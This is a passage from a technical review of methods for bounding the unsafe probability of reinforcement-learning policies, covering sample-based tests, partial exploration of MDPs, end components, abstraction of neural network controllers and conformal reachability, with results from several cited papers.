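They then measured how many samples it took to find the maximum probability of an event, over all policies, to a chosen precision. The models had between 62 and 345,120 states. The main comparison was with a 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, the only earlier sound method they knew of, which they reprogrammed because the original code didn't divide the error correctly. These are four of the results, rounded and all at 90% confidence:

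| Model | States | Precision | 2019 algorithm | Usual procedure with Clopper-Pearson | ValueTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csma (network protocol) | 1,038 | 0.1 | 390,000 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| pacman (risk of a crash) | 1,272 | 0.05 | 90,000 | 34,000 | 47,000 |
| evade-mdp | 613 | 0.2 | 10,007,000 | 4,466,000 | 317,000 |
| manymecs | 62 | 0.05 | 1,941,000 | 465,000 | 401,000 |

The fourth column of numbers, for the usual procedure, uses the slower schedule for dividing the error among checks, so it is sound too.

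Kueffner and colleagues scored each method by dividing its sample count by that of the best method for the same model and averaging the ratios. ValueTest scored 1.3 and the 2019 algorithm scored 50, which is the source of their headline figure of 50 times fewer samples. The ratio between the 2019 algorithm and ValueTest is about 38.

Confidence sequences account for only part of that difference. The 2019 algorithm waits for at least 100,000 runs between checks, so it often collects far more data than it needs. A version with nearly the same statistics but more frequent checks scored 22, and the usual procedure with Clopper-Pearson intervals and the slower schedule scored 5.9. ValueTest improves on that procedure by a further factor of four to five on average, though the usual procedure did better on pacman. ValueTest also ran out of time on one model, with a limit of two minutes per run.

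All these counts are for the maximum unsafe probability over all policies. Estimating it for one fixed policy to within 0.05 at 90% confidence takes about 600 complete runs, even with Hoeffding's inequality.

Bongers and colleagues are developing confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation, where the data comes from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In a small grid game, an ordinary confidence interval missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the confidence sequence's error rate stayed within its limit. Their sequences are only approximately valid, and only for large samples, so they don't give a sound bound. But they need weaker assumptions than exact confidence sequences, whose assumptions Bongers considers too restrictive for many reinforcement learning problems.

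### Why a retrained policy needs fresh runs

A confidence sequence lets a tester keep sampling the same policy for as long as they like, but not change the policy in response to the results and still count the old runs. Suppose a policy fails in 5 of 100 test scenarios and its developers retrain it until it handles all 100. The zero-failure bound of about 3% doesn't apply, because they chose the new policy for its success in these scenarios. It may have learned to handle those five and still fail in 5% of all others.

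*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026) avoids this mistake by adding failed scenarios only to the training set and restarting the test with new scenarios after every retraining. A scenario counts as failed if the policy breaks a safety limit or performs worse than promised. A policy that passes has a violation probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. By the zero-failure bound, this guarantee requires 459 scenarios without a violation.

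The method starts with a small region of starting states and enlarges it in one direction at a time, repeating the cycle of training and testing after each step. If it finds no policy that passes, it returns to the previous one. The final region was 6 times as large as the original for a cart balancing a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone.

Four policies trained with more common forms of reinforcement learning failed the same test, with violation rates between 2.6% and 13.7% for the cart in the original region. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody retrained those policies on the scenarios in which they failed.

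Each test allows the full 1% chance of error, so the stated confidence doesn't account for the many candidates tested. The schedule for an unknown number of checks also fixes this if test i gets 6/(π²i²) of the 1%. The tenth test then needs 966 clean scenarios instead of 459, and the extra ones are easy to run in a simulator.

The quadrotor policies from the first stage passed the test for the original region, but neither could complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken them outside the region, or the second simulator may have behaved differently from the first. The final policies completed the course and also flew a real drone, even in wind from a large fan.

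After retraining, a tester using an interval MDP can keep the transition counts, query the new policy and compute its bounds without collecting more data from the environment. The intervals describe the environment, and if they are all correct, the bounds hold for every policy at once, including one chosen using the same data. Schnitzer and colleagues still need separate environments for training and testing, because their guarantee is about unsampled environments and training fits the policy to the environments used in training.

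However, the new bounds may be wide. A retrained policy often avoids the states where the old policy failed and takes routes that the old policy seldom used. The counts along those routes are small, so the adversary has a lot of freedom, and the tester will need more samples in those states.

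## Exploring part of the model, and the trouble with loops

The bounds so far for a known model or an interval MDP come from repeatedly updating a value for every state. Brázdil and colleagues put this approach's limit at a few million states, beyond which computers run out of time or memory. But a single policy may visit only a small part of a large model, and that part is often enough for a tight bound.

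### Bounds from the states explored so far

Suppose the tester can query a deterministic, memoryless policy and has a program that takes any state and action and returns the possible next states and their probabilities. Such a program can be short even if a full list of states would not fit in memory.

The tester keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each state. Both are 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if the run has ended safely there. Any other state starts with a pessimistic value of 1 and an optimistic value of 0, as if a run that enters it were certain to fail or certain not to. The tester then repeats these steps:

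1. Simulate a run from the initial state, querying the policy in each new state, until the run fails or ends safely.
2. Go back along the run from its end to its start. In each state, replace the pessimistic value with the average pessimistic value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Do the same for the optimistic value.
3. Stop when the two values of the initial state are close enough, or when both lie on the same side of the safety threshold.

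Going backwards through a run carries its result to the initial state in one pass, whereas going forwards would carry it back only one state per run.

In the three-state example, where the policy plays a, d and f, the first run will probably pass through s1. The tester sets both values of s1 to 0.2. The pessimistic value of s0 becomes 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.28, and the optimistic value becomes 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. If the threshold is 0.3, the tester can declare the policy safe without looking at s2. The restricted model gave a narrower range after the same two queries, 0.19 to 0.23, because it included the actions available in s2.

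The tester doesn't have to draw the next state according to its true probability. The updates use the exact probabilities, so choosing runs selectively doesn't bias the bounds. The formula for the gap in the restricted model suggests steering runs towards states where both the probability of a visit and the difference between the two values are large. After the first run in the example, only s2 still has a gap. An ordinary simulation would reach it in one run out of ten, but the tester can go there straight away.

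### Finding the worst policy in a large model

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses this approach to find the maximum probability of an event over all policies. Each action now has an upper and a lower value, and a state takes the highest upper value and the highest lower value among its actions. Both of the state's values therefore bound the maximum probability from that state.

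The simulated run always takes the action with the highest upper value and breaks ties at random. If the action is as dangerous as its upper value suggests, exploring it raises the lower value. If not, its upper value falls until another action has a higher one. Once an action's upper value is below the lower value of an alternative, the algorithm never needs to try it again and can ignore any states that only this action leads to.

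Brázdil and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the next state: drawing it at random with its true probability, picking the one with the largest gap between its values, and taking all possible next states in turn. They compared the algorithm with the fastest method in PRISM, a widely used model checker. These are the times in seconds for the largest version of each model:

| Model | States | PRISM | Random | Largest gap | In turn |
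|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| mer, q = 0.9999 | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| mer, q = 0.0001 | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states in the models. The worst policy can reach only hundreds of states.

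The last two rows show the value of steering. Changing the parameter q makes some important states very unlikely, so random runs seldom reach them and take six times as long. The other two rules are hardly affected, because they don't depend on rare events happening by chance.

Four models are a small sample, and partial exploration doesn't always help. In the 2025 journal version, Brázdil and colleagues report that PET, a later tool built on the same idea, is orders of magnitude faster on several families of models, but on others it has to explore almost the whole model.

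The algorithm's bounds can be correct even when the action with the highest upper value is not the most dangerous one. Suppose action a fails with probability 0.5, while action b returns to the same state with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends safely. Action b never causes a failure, but its upper value starts at 1 and falls gradually, to 0.8, 0.64 and then 0.512. If the required precision is 0.02, the algorithm stops there with correct bounds of 0.5 and 0.512, and b still has the highest upper value. To find a dangerous policy as well as its probability of failure, it is better to choose the action with the highest lower value, which here is a.

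### Why value iteration needs an upper value

In this comparison, PRISM used ordinary value iteration, which repeats the recursion until the values hardly change. The results were accurate on these models, but accuracy is not guaranteed in general, because values that change very slowly may still be far from correct.

Suppose a machine fails with probability one in ten million at each step, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. Its probability of eventually failing is 0.5. The first update raises the estimate of that probability from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops when no estimate changes by more than a millionth would stop here and report a risk of one in ten million.

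A formula gives a number of updates that is always enough, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the model, and most models need far fewer. Haddad and Monmege and, independently, Brázdil and colleagues found a better stopping rule, which is to compute a second set of values that starts at 1 and falls, and to stop when the two sets are close. Interval iteration, Haddad and Monmege's method, does this for the whole model at once. It takes about 23 million updates to bring the machine's two values within 0.01 of each other. This is slow, but the program can't stop early with a wrong answer.

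Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration doesn't combine well with partial exploration, which needs upper values from the beginning to decide where to go.

### How loops keep the bounds apart

The upper values don't always fall to the right number. Consider a state with two actions: "stay", which returns to the same state, and "leave", which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends safely. A policy that stays forever never fails, so the maximum unsafe probability is 0.1. The update for the upper value is

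U = max(U, 0.1).

If U starts at 1, it remains 1 forever. The lower value reaches 0.1 after one update, so the gap never shrinks below 0.9. Simulation also gets stuck. Once the algorithm has tried "leave", "stay" has the higher upper value, so the algorithm keeps choosing "stay" and the run never ends.

Any number from 0.1 to 1 solves the equation U = max(U, 0.1). Iteration from below finds the smallest solution, which is the true value, but iteration from above does not.

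If a robot can go back and forth between two rooms, the upper value of each room can stay at 1 because the upper value of the other is 1. Deleting every action that leads straight back to its own state would not fix this, because each of the robot's moves leads to the other room.

The general name for such a trap is an end component. It consists of a set of states and some of the actions available in them, with two properties:

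- none of these actions can lead out of the set;
- using only these actions, a policy can get from any state in the set to any other.

A policy can therefore remain in an end component forever. A loop that a run must eventually leave is not an end component and causes no lasting problem. For example, if an action returns to the same state with probability 0.99, the upper value still falls, but slowly. Brázdil and colleagues prove that when the only end components are a final unsafe state and a final safe state, the upper and lower values always meet, provided the algorithm keeps returning to the actions with the highest upper values and all their possible next states.

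### Collapsing and deflating

All states in an end component have the same maximum unsafe probability, as do the states in each group that Meggendorfer and colleagues merge to save samples. The algorithm can therefore collapse the component into a single state. It deletes the internal actions, keeps every action that could lead out, and adds an action called "remain", which has value 1 if the component contains an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

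In the example, the collapsed state has the actions "leave", with value 0.1, and "remain", with value 0. The next update gives max(0.1, 0) = 0.1, which closes the gap.

Interval iteration finds and collapses all maximal end components before it starts, so it needs the graph of the whole model. Brázdil and colleagues instead search the explored states for end components periodically during the simulation. This is safe because the algorithm has access to every possible next state of each action it examines, so a set of explored states that looks closed under certain actions is also closed under them in the full model.

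Deflating is an alternative that keeps the states separate. The algorithm finds the highest upper value of any action that leads out of the component and lowers the upper value of every state in the component to that number. In the example, this again gives 0.1. Researchers use deflating for games between two opposing players, where states in the same component can have different values, so merging them would be wrong.

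The minimum unsafe probability needs a similar correction, but a simpler one than the maximum does. In the example, the minimum is 0, achieved by staying in the loop forever, but its upper value falls only to 0.1, since min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1. If an end component contains no unsafe state, the minimum is 0 in all its states.

### When a learned policy escapes the problem

Once the tester has queried a deterministic policy in every state the policy can reach, the restricted model has only one action in each of those states. If the policy picks "leave", "stay" is removed from the model and both values become 0.1.

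If the policy picks "stay", however, its upper value remains 1 even though it never fails. A robot that parks and waits forever would look as dangerous as one certain to crash. Full sampling removes the loops the policy doesn't use, but not those it gets stuck in. The tester can solve this with Parker's method, which first sets the value to 0 in every state that cannot lead to an unsafe one.

End components can remain if some reachable states are still unqueried. Suppose the robot's policy goes from room A to room B, where the robot could go back or leave. Querying A alone doesn't remove the loop, because the worst-case calculation still allows the robot to go back from B. If a query in B then shows that the robot leaves, the end component disappears.

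The upper value also converges for a random policy that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, if the tester knows this probability, but it takes about 450 updates to come within 0.01 of the true value. If the tester knows only that the policy sometimes stays and sometimes leaves, both actions have to remain in the model, so it contains the end component again.

These problems don't arise with a step limit, because every run then ends. To use partial exploration with a limit of b steps, the tester adds a step counter to the state. This multiplies the number of states by b + 1, but Brázdil and colleagues point out that the explored part can still be small.

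### The same idea without transition probabilities

Brázdil and colleagues also give an algorithm for someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities and can only start runs in the initial state. The user must supply the actions available in each state, an upper limit on the total number of actions, and a lower limit on the transition probabilities. The algorithm is based on delayed Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that collects many samples of an action before changing that action's estimated value.

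After m visits to an action, the algorithm averages the upper values of the m next states it has seen. If this average is more than 2τ below the action's current upper value, the algorithm lowers that value to the average plus τ. The small margin τ protects against an unrepresentative sample. Lower values work the same way in the other direction. When an action's updates keep failing, the algorithm stops trying to update that action until some other value has changed.

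The difficulty is how small τ has to be. For N states and a required precision of ε, the algorithm uses

τ = ε · pᴺ / (6N),

where p is the smallest probability of any possible move when the policy picks actions uniformly at random. The factor pᴺ covers the worst case, in which a run can learn about an important state only by making N unlikely moves in a row. The number of visits, m, grows in proportion to 1/τ², apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10 states, 20 actions, p = 0.1, a precision of 0.1 and 90% confidence, the algorithm needs about 7 · 10²⁶ visits to an action before it first tries to change that action's value.

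Brázdil and colleagues call the bounds from this version impractical. They aimed to prove that finite runs from the initial state can bound the maximum with no step limit, even if the algorithm stores only a fixed number of values per action. For actual testing, interval MDPs are better because they need far fewer samples.

This version also has to guess where the end components are. If a run has lasted 2i³ steps without ending, the algorithm treats the actions that occurred at least i times as an end component. The guess is wrong if one of those actions has a rare way out that the run never took. The lower limit on the transition probabilities makes it possible to choose i large enough to keep this risk within the allowed error.

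The 2025 version corrects two errors in the 2014 proof for this algorithm. The original proof included the claim that the algorithm eventually follows a nearly optimal policy, which the example with actions a and b disproves. It also applied a Chernoff bound, which requires independent events, to events that depend on each other. Brázdil and colleagues found similar errors in the paper that introduced delayed Q-learning, and their new argument can also repair the proof there.

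### Several kinds of failure at once

A robot might collide, fall over or lose contact with its operator. A safety requirement may limit the combination of these failures' probabilities, for example by capping each one separately or capping a total weighted by severity. Bao and colleagues call the set of permitted combinations the safe region and assume it is convex. They ask whether every policy's combination of failure probabilities lies inside it.

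Their algorithm comes from Watanabe and Unno (2026). It keeps an outer approximation, a set that certainly contains the combinations of all policies, and shrinks it step by step:

1. Start with all combinations of probabilities that add up to at most 1.
2. Choose a weight for each kind of failure and compute an upper bound u on the weighted sum of the failure probabilities over all policies.
3. If this calculation turns up a policy whose combination lies outside the safe region, report that the model is unsafe.
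4. Otherwise, remove every combination with a weighted sum above u. If the rest lies inside the safe region, report that the model is safe. If not, return to step 2.

Bao and colleagues use "query" for step 2, which analyses the whole MDP rather than requesting an action from a policy. The choice of weights matters because a query is wasted if the outer approximation is already tight in the direction they define.

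For weights w, let h(O, w) be the highest weighted sum in the outer approximation O and h(S, w) the highest in the safe region S. The next query uses the weights that maximise

(h(O, w) − h(S, w)) / h(E, w),

where E is a set that serves as the unit of measurement. Watanabe and Unno's original rule measures ordinary straight-line distance. The second rule uses a cube, which measures the largest excess in any one probability. The third, the gauge rule, uses the safe region itself, so it measures how many times larger that region would have to be to contain the outer approximation.

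Suppose the requirement limits the sum of two failure probabilities to 0.25, and the tester knows so far that the first is at most 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The straight-line rule picks weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the cube rule picks 1 and 0, and the gauge rule picks 1/2 and 1/2. Only the gauge rule's query bounds the sum itself, so if the model is safe, one exact answer proves it. The cube rule's query could prove it only if the first kind of failure were impossible.

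Bao and colleagues tested the rules on 24 problems with 4 to 10 kinds of failure and allowed up to 50 queries for each. They expected half of the problems to be safe and half unsafe:

| Rule | Safe: decided | Safe: queries | Safe: seconds | Unsafe: decided | Unsafe: queries | Unsafe: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 10 of 12 | 247 | 3,316.6 | 12 of 12 | 58 | 88.7 |
| Cube | 9 of 12 | 284 | 893.7 | 12 of 12 | 58 | 63.1 |
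| Gauge | 12 of 12 | 78 | 105.3 | 12 of 12 | 24 | 35.0 |

Unsafe problems took less time because a single bad policy is enough to show that they are unsafe. Two older methods, which approximate the set of possible combinations without taking the safe region into account, decided only 5 and 9 of the 12 safe problems.

Most of the gauge rule's advantage in time comes from choosing queries faster. On the safe problems, the straight-line rule spent 3,045 of its 3,317 seconds choosing weights, and each query took about a second. In a larger model, where each query might take hours, the number of queries would matter more, and the gauge rule's lead in that number is about threefold. Bao and colleagues built all the test problems and used the same type of quadratic safe region throughout, so the lead may differ on other problems. Two of the undecided results came from numerical failures, not from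 the limit on queries. The gauge rule doesn't work if the requirement is that some failure probability be exactly zero.

If this method finds the model safe, that result covers every policy, including any learned one, but an "unsafe" result may be irrelevant to a learned policy that never makes the dangerous choices. Applying the method to the restricted model would narrow the question to policies that agree with the actions sampled so far. Once the tester has fully sampled a deterministic policy, only one combination of failure probabilities remains, and the tester can calculate each one separately without choosing weights.

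## Large and continuous state spaces

Partial exploration helps when a policy visits few states, but it handles each one separately. A robot's position, speed and heading are real numbers, so even a small range of starting positions contains infinitely many states, and two runs almost never pass through exactly the same one. A tester who wants to bound the unsafe probability over such a range has to reason about whole regions of states.

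### From a point to a region

Suppose a car's controller reads the distance x to an obstacle, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and brakes whenever its network's output is positive. The output is

1 − 200 · ReLU(x − 0.50) + 400 · ReLU(x − 0.51) − 200 · ReLU(x − 0.52),

where ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 almost everywhere, but between 0.50 and 0.52 it dips to −1 and comes back, so the car doesn't brake when x is between 0.505 and 0.515. A tester who queries the controller at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1 sees it brake all 51 times.

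The same problem arises with real controllers. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) plots the advisories that an aircraft collision-avoidance network gives to pilots. Each advisory appears to fill a solid area, but the plot uses a finite number of points, so the areas could have gaps that it doesn't show.

A tester who has the network's weights can calculate what the network does over a whole region. The simplest way is to propagate a range of inputs through it. For example, another braking network might output 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between −0.4 and 1.1. This is inconclusive because the range includes negative numbers. The true range is 0.1 to 0.6, but the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.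 Splitting the region in half gives calculated ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 for the lower half and 0.1 to 1.1 for the upper half, which proves that the car brakes at every x between 0 and 1.

Branch and bound splits a region until the answer for each piece is clear. Marzari and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

A tester without the weights may still know a limit on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz constant. In the first example, the output changes by at most 200 per unit of x, so a query that returns an output of 1 proves that the car brakes everywhere within 0.005 of that point. Covering the range this way takes at least 100 queries, or 100 million with four such variables. The tester also has to see the output itself, because the action jumps from braking to not braking even when the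 output changes smoothly.

A statistical statement takes less work to establish, but it covers a distribution of states instead of each state. If the car brakes in all 300 randomly drawn states, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that it fails to brake in at most about 1% of states. The first network meets this bound, but every car that approaches the obstacle slowly enough passes through the gap, so a small share of dangerous states can affect a large share of runs.

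In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a distribution of inputs. They use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, divide the input space along it, and then refine the pieces. The total probability of the pieces proved safe is a lower bound, and one minus the total probability of the pieces proved unsafe is an upper bound. The range covers one decision by the network, not a whole run.

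### Proving that an action is never taken

The aircraft study divides the state space into cells, which take the place of states in the restricted model. It uses a network verifier to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell, then calculates the maximum probability of reaching a dangerous cell if any of these advisories could occur.

Although one query to a deterministic policy rules out every other action in that state, no number of queries can rule out an action in a cell. If a tester removes "don't brake" from the car's model after 51 queries, the pessimistic and optimistic bounds may coincide at a value that is too low, just as they can when a sample misses one of a random policy's actions.

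Analysis of a cell can show that the network always takes an action there or that it never does. If it shows neither, the action stays in the model, which may loosen the bound but keeps it sound. A single query can prove that the policy takes an action somewhere in the cell, so queries are useful for finding actions that have to stay in the model.

### Bacci and Parker's abstractions

An abstraction replaces infinitely many states with a finite number of regions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) builds one for neural network policies whose actions sometimes fail. The method starts with a box of initial states and uses branch and bound to split it into pieces in which the policy takes a single action. For each piece, it calculates a new box that contains every possible next state, then repeats. The result is an MDP in which an adversary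 chooses the piece that contains the true state, so the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state in this MDP is an upper bound on the true probability.

They tested this on a pendulum and a pole-balancing cart, where each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice by mistake. The longest horizon they reached was seven steps, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. They had no lower bounds, so a high upper bound could mean either that the policy was dangerous or that the boxes were too coarse.

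With a probabilistic policy, the probability of each action also varies within a region. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action in a region, which gives an interval MDP. They split regions where these probabilities vary too much.

The bounds depend heavily on the settings. For a car with adaptive cruise control, the upper bound on the probability of an unsafe event within seven steps was 0.031 with octagonal regions, a strict limit on the variation, and no merging of regions. It was 0.62 with rectangles, a looser limit, and merging. The first calculation took 152 minutes and the second took 29. The settings don't affect the car's true risk, so the difference comes entirely from over-approximation, which means including behaviour that can't happen.

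### Policy predicate abstraction

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) bounds the probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state under a deterministic policy represented by a ReLU network. The state variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits, so the state space is finite, but it can be far too large to list. An action may have several possible effects, each with its own known probabilities, and an adversary chooses among them.

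The method groups states by predicates, which are conditions such as "x + y ≤ 1" that each state either meets or doesn't. States that meet exactly the same predicates form one abstract state. A transition from one abstract state to others goes into the model only if a solver finds a real state that satisfies three conditions:

- the environment allows the action there;
- the possible results of the action lie in the right abstract states;
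- the policy picks that action there.

Ordinary predicate abstraction leaves out the last condition, so it keeps transitions that the policy never makes. Checking this condition takes a lot of computation because the solver has to handle every ReLU in the network as a separate constraint. But when the solver finds that no such state exists, it has proved that the policy never makes this transition.

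Every real run matches a run in the abstraction, so the maximum unsafe probability there is an upper bound on the real one. To find out whether the policy meets a threshold, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others.
2. Build the abstraction and find the start and the adversary's choices that give the highest unsafe probability. If this is at most the threshold, report that the policy is safe.
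3. Otherwise, collect abstract paths to unsafe states, beginning with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the threshold.
4. Check whether real runs can follow these paths. If they can, report that the policy is unsafe. If the check fails, add predicates that separate the states responsible and return to step 2.

A counterexample that no real run can produce is called spurious. Vinzent and colleagues distinguish four causes:

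| | The environment prevents it | The policy prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| One path | Each move is possible from some state in its group, but no run can make all the moves in sequence | The environment allows the whole path, but the policy picks another action in the states that a run can reach |
| Several paths together | Each path is possible, but too few of them from the same start | The environment allows enough paths from one start, but the policy's actions do not |

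The bottom row is specific to probabilities. Suppose a robot drifts left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.3. From one start, only drifting left eventually leads to a fall, and from another, only drifting right does. If the two starts belong to the same abstract state, the abstraction can add these probabilities and give a risk of 0.6, although the true risk from either start is 0.3. Adding a predicate that separates the two starts fixes this.

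When the policy prevents a path, the algorithm compares the state that justified the transition with the states that runs can reach. It adds predicates that separate the two, and these predicates gradually trace the boundary where the network switches from one action to another. The algorithm tests the environment first because that test doesn't involve the network.

The final check, for several paths under the policy, is incomplete. It tests only one set of paths and requires all of them to be possible from the same starting state, so it can reject a real counterexample. The algorithm then refines the abstraction unnecessarily, but it doesn't give a wrong answer. It always terminates, because there are finitely many states and every refinement separates at least two of them, though in the worst case it has to separate them all.

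To get bounds instead of a yes or no, the algorithm repeats this for a series of thresholds, reusing the predicates it has already found. The upper bound is the lowest maximum probability it has computed from any abstraction, and the lower bound is the highest probability it has confirmed with real paths. In the main tests, the threshold started at 0 and moved in steps of 0.05, and the algorithm stopped once the bounds were at most 0.05 apart. If the algorithm runs out of time, its current bounds are still valid.

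### Bounds reached and failures

Vinzent and colleagues used three planning problems. In Blocksworld, the policy fails if too many blocks end up on the table, where they sometimes fall by accident. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a tile may slip into a forbidden position. In Transport, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run could use 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. These are some of the results:

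| Problem | Units per layer | Bounds on the unsafe probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Tile puzzle | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 1.5 hours |
| Tile puzzle | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | did not finish |
| Transport | 16 | 0.1 to 1 | did not finish |

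The algorithm finished on 16 of 32 test cases. In five of the others, the bounds were less than 0.3 apart when it stopped. In ten, including all four Transport cases, the bounds were still at 0.1 and 1. The algorithm had found real failures in those ten cases but had not lowered the upper bound.

The lowest upper bound on the unsafe probability in any test was 0.19, and in ten of the 16 completed cases the probability was at least 0.95. The method has therefore shown that several policies are dangerous, but it has not yet certified one that most people would call safe. The policies may be safer in practice, because the bounds assume the worst starting state and the worst choices by the adversary.

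Policies with a filter that removes impossible actions were especially hard, and nine of 13 such cases did not finish. The filter makes training easier, but the resulting counterexamples often consist of many unlikely paths, sometimes more than 10,000.

Trying many thresholds added less time than one might expect. For one four-block policy, the algorithm took 399 seconds to prove that the risk was at most 0.5 when it tested only that threshold, and 1,145 seconds when it tested the full series. For another, it did not finish when it tested 0.5 alone, but it proved the same bound in 2,056 seconds with the full series, because the predicates from easier thresholds helped.

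Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general model checkers, including PRISM and the partial-exploration tool PET. Only one configuration, which used Storm, solved any case. It took 180 seconds on a six-block problem that their own method solved in less than 80. But they had to rewrite each network in the model checker's input language, and these tools were not designed to handle networks written that way. They did not test a tool such as COOL-MC, which only has to query the network.

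*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised a 2022 version of the method for requiring the network's weights, a formal model of the environment and handwritten predicates. The refinement loop now finds the predicates, but the method still requires the weights and the formal model, and it doesn't yet handle continuous variables.

### Measuring the cost of over-approximation

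A region can fail verification because the policy is unsafe there or because the calculation is too coarse. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one variable at a time with a fixed number, so a box of states splits exactly into smaller boxes with one action each. The environment is known and has no randomness. The only approximation for boxes comes from enclosing the next states in a slightly larger box, since they may not fill one exactly.

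For the pole-balancing task CartPole, the median enlargement in one step was at most 0.02% of the box's width, over 18,581 boxes. But if a box extends even slightly past a boundary in the tree, the calculation has to follow an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces add up over many steps. König and colleagues took the part of the starting region that led to the first apparent failure and cut it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe beyond that step, so the apparent failure in those cases was an artefact.

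The results were better for MountainCar, in which a car has to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. The regions were zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can represent how position and speed are related. The method couldn't prove success for 2,737 starting regions. Simulation found a real failure in 2,698 of them, or 98.6%, so over-approximation can explain at most 39. The results would probably be worse for neural networks, because their decision boundaries don't line up with the sides of a box.

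VESPA also shows how rarely a well-trained policy can fail. König and colleagues selected six CartPole policies with nearly perfect average scores. They proved all six safe for 10 steps, the horizon of an earlier study, but could prove none safe for 200 steps and one for only 27. For one of the six, they drew 100 million random starts and found 12 that failed within 200 steps, an estimated failure probability of about one in eight million per run. They still consider a probabilistic guarantee insufficient for safety-critical uses and require success from every start.

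VESPA is mainly meant to repair policies by retraining them from the regions where verification failed. In MountainCar, 53 of 60 attempts produced a policy that was proved to succeed from every start, compared with 46 when retraining used ordinary starts. In CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for ordinary starts. No CartPole policy was proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average CartPole score also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

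König and colleagues infer from these improvements that false counterexamples are too rare to harm retraining. But the improvements are weak evidence that the counterexamples are real, because training in a nearly dangerous region could also make a policy safer.

### Conformal reachability

All these abstractions require a model of the environment. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn one from data and then measure how wrong it is:

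1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Feeding its predictions back into it gives a predicted run of K steps from any start.
2. Run the policy in the real environment from fresh random starts. Reduce each run to a single score, the largest gap between the predicted and real states, with a weight for each step.
3. Choose a margin that the score of a new run exceeds with probability at most α.
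4. For a new start, draw a region around each predicted state, with its size set by the margin and the step's weight. The start passes if none of these regions touches an unsafe state.
5. Check many new starts and calculate the guarantee from the share that pass.

Step 3 uses conformal prediction, a method for turning past errors into a margin for future ones. Suppose there are nine calibration runs and a tenth run is drawn in the same way. The tenth score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it is the largest with probability 1/10, and the largest of the first nine scores is a valid margin for α = 0.1. With n calibration runs, the margin is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 runs, 100 to choose the weights and 900 to set the margin, so their margin for α = 0.1 is the 811th smallest score.

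The method requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs with the same policy, environment and distribution of starts meet this requirement. An early error affects later steps, so the steps within a run aren't exchangeable and each run counts as one sample. The assumption fails if the policy is retrained after calibration, a motor wears or the distribution of starts changes. The prediction network doesn't have to be accurate, and the environment doesn't have to change smoothly. A poor network gives wide margins, so few starts pass, but the margins are still valid.

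A simpler alternative is to divide α among the steps and calculate a separate margin for each. In most experiments, the two methods gave nearly the same result. However, with 1,000 calibration runs and α = 0.1, separate margins work for at most 100 steps, because beyond that the required rank is higher than the number of runs.

If a share v of N new starts pass, Ma and colleagues give the following lower bound on the probability that a run is safe:

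(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

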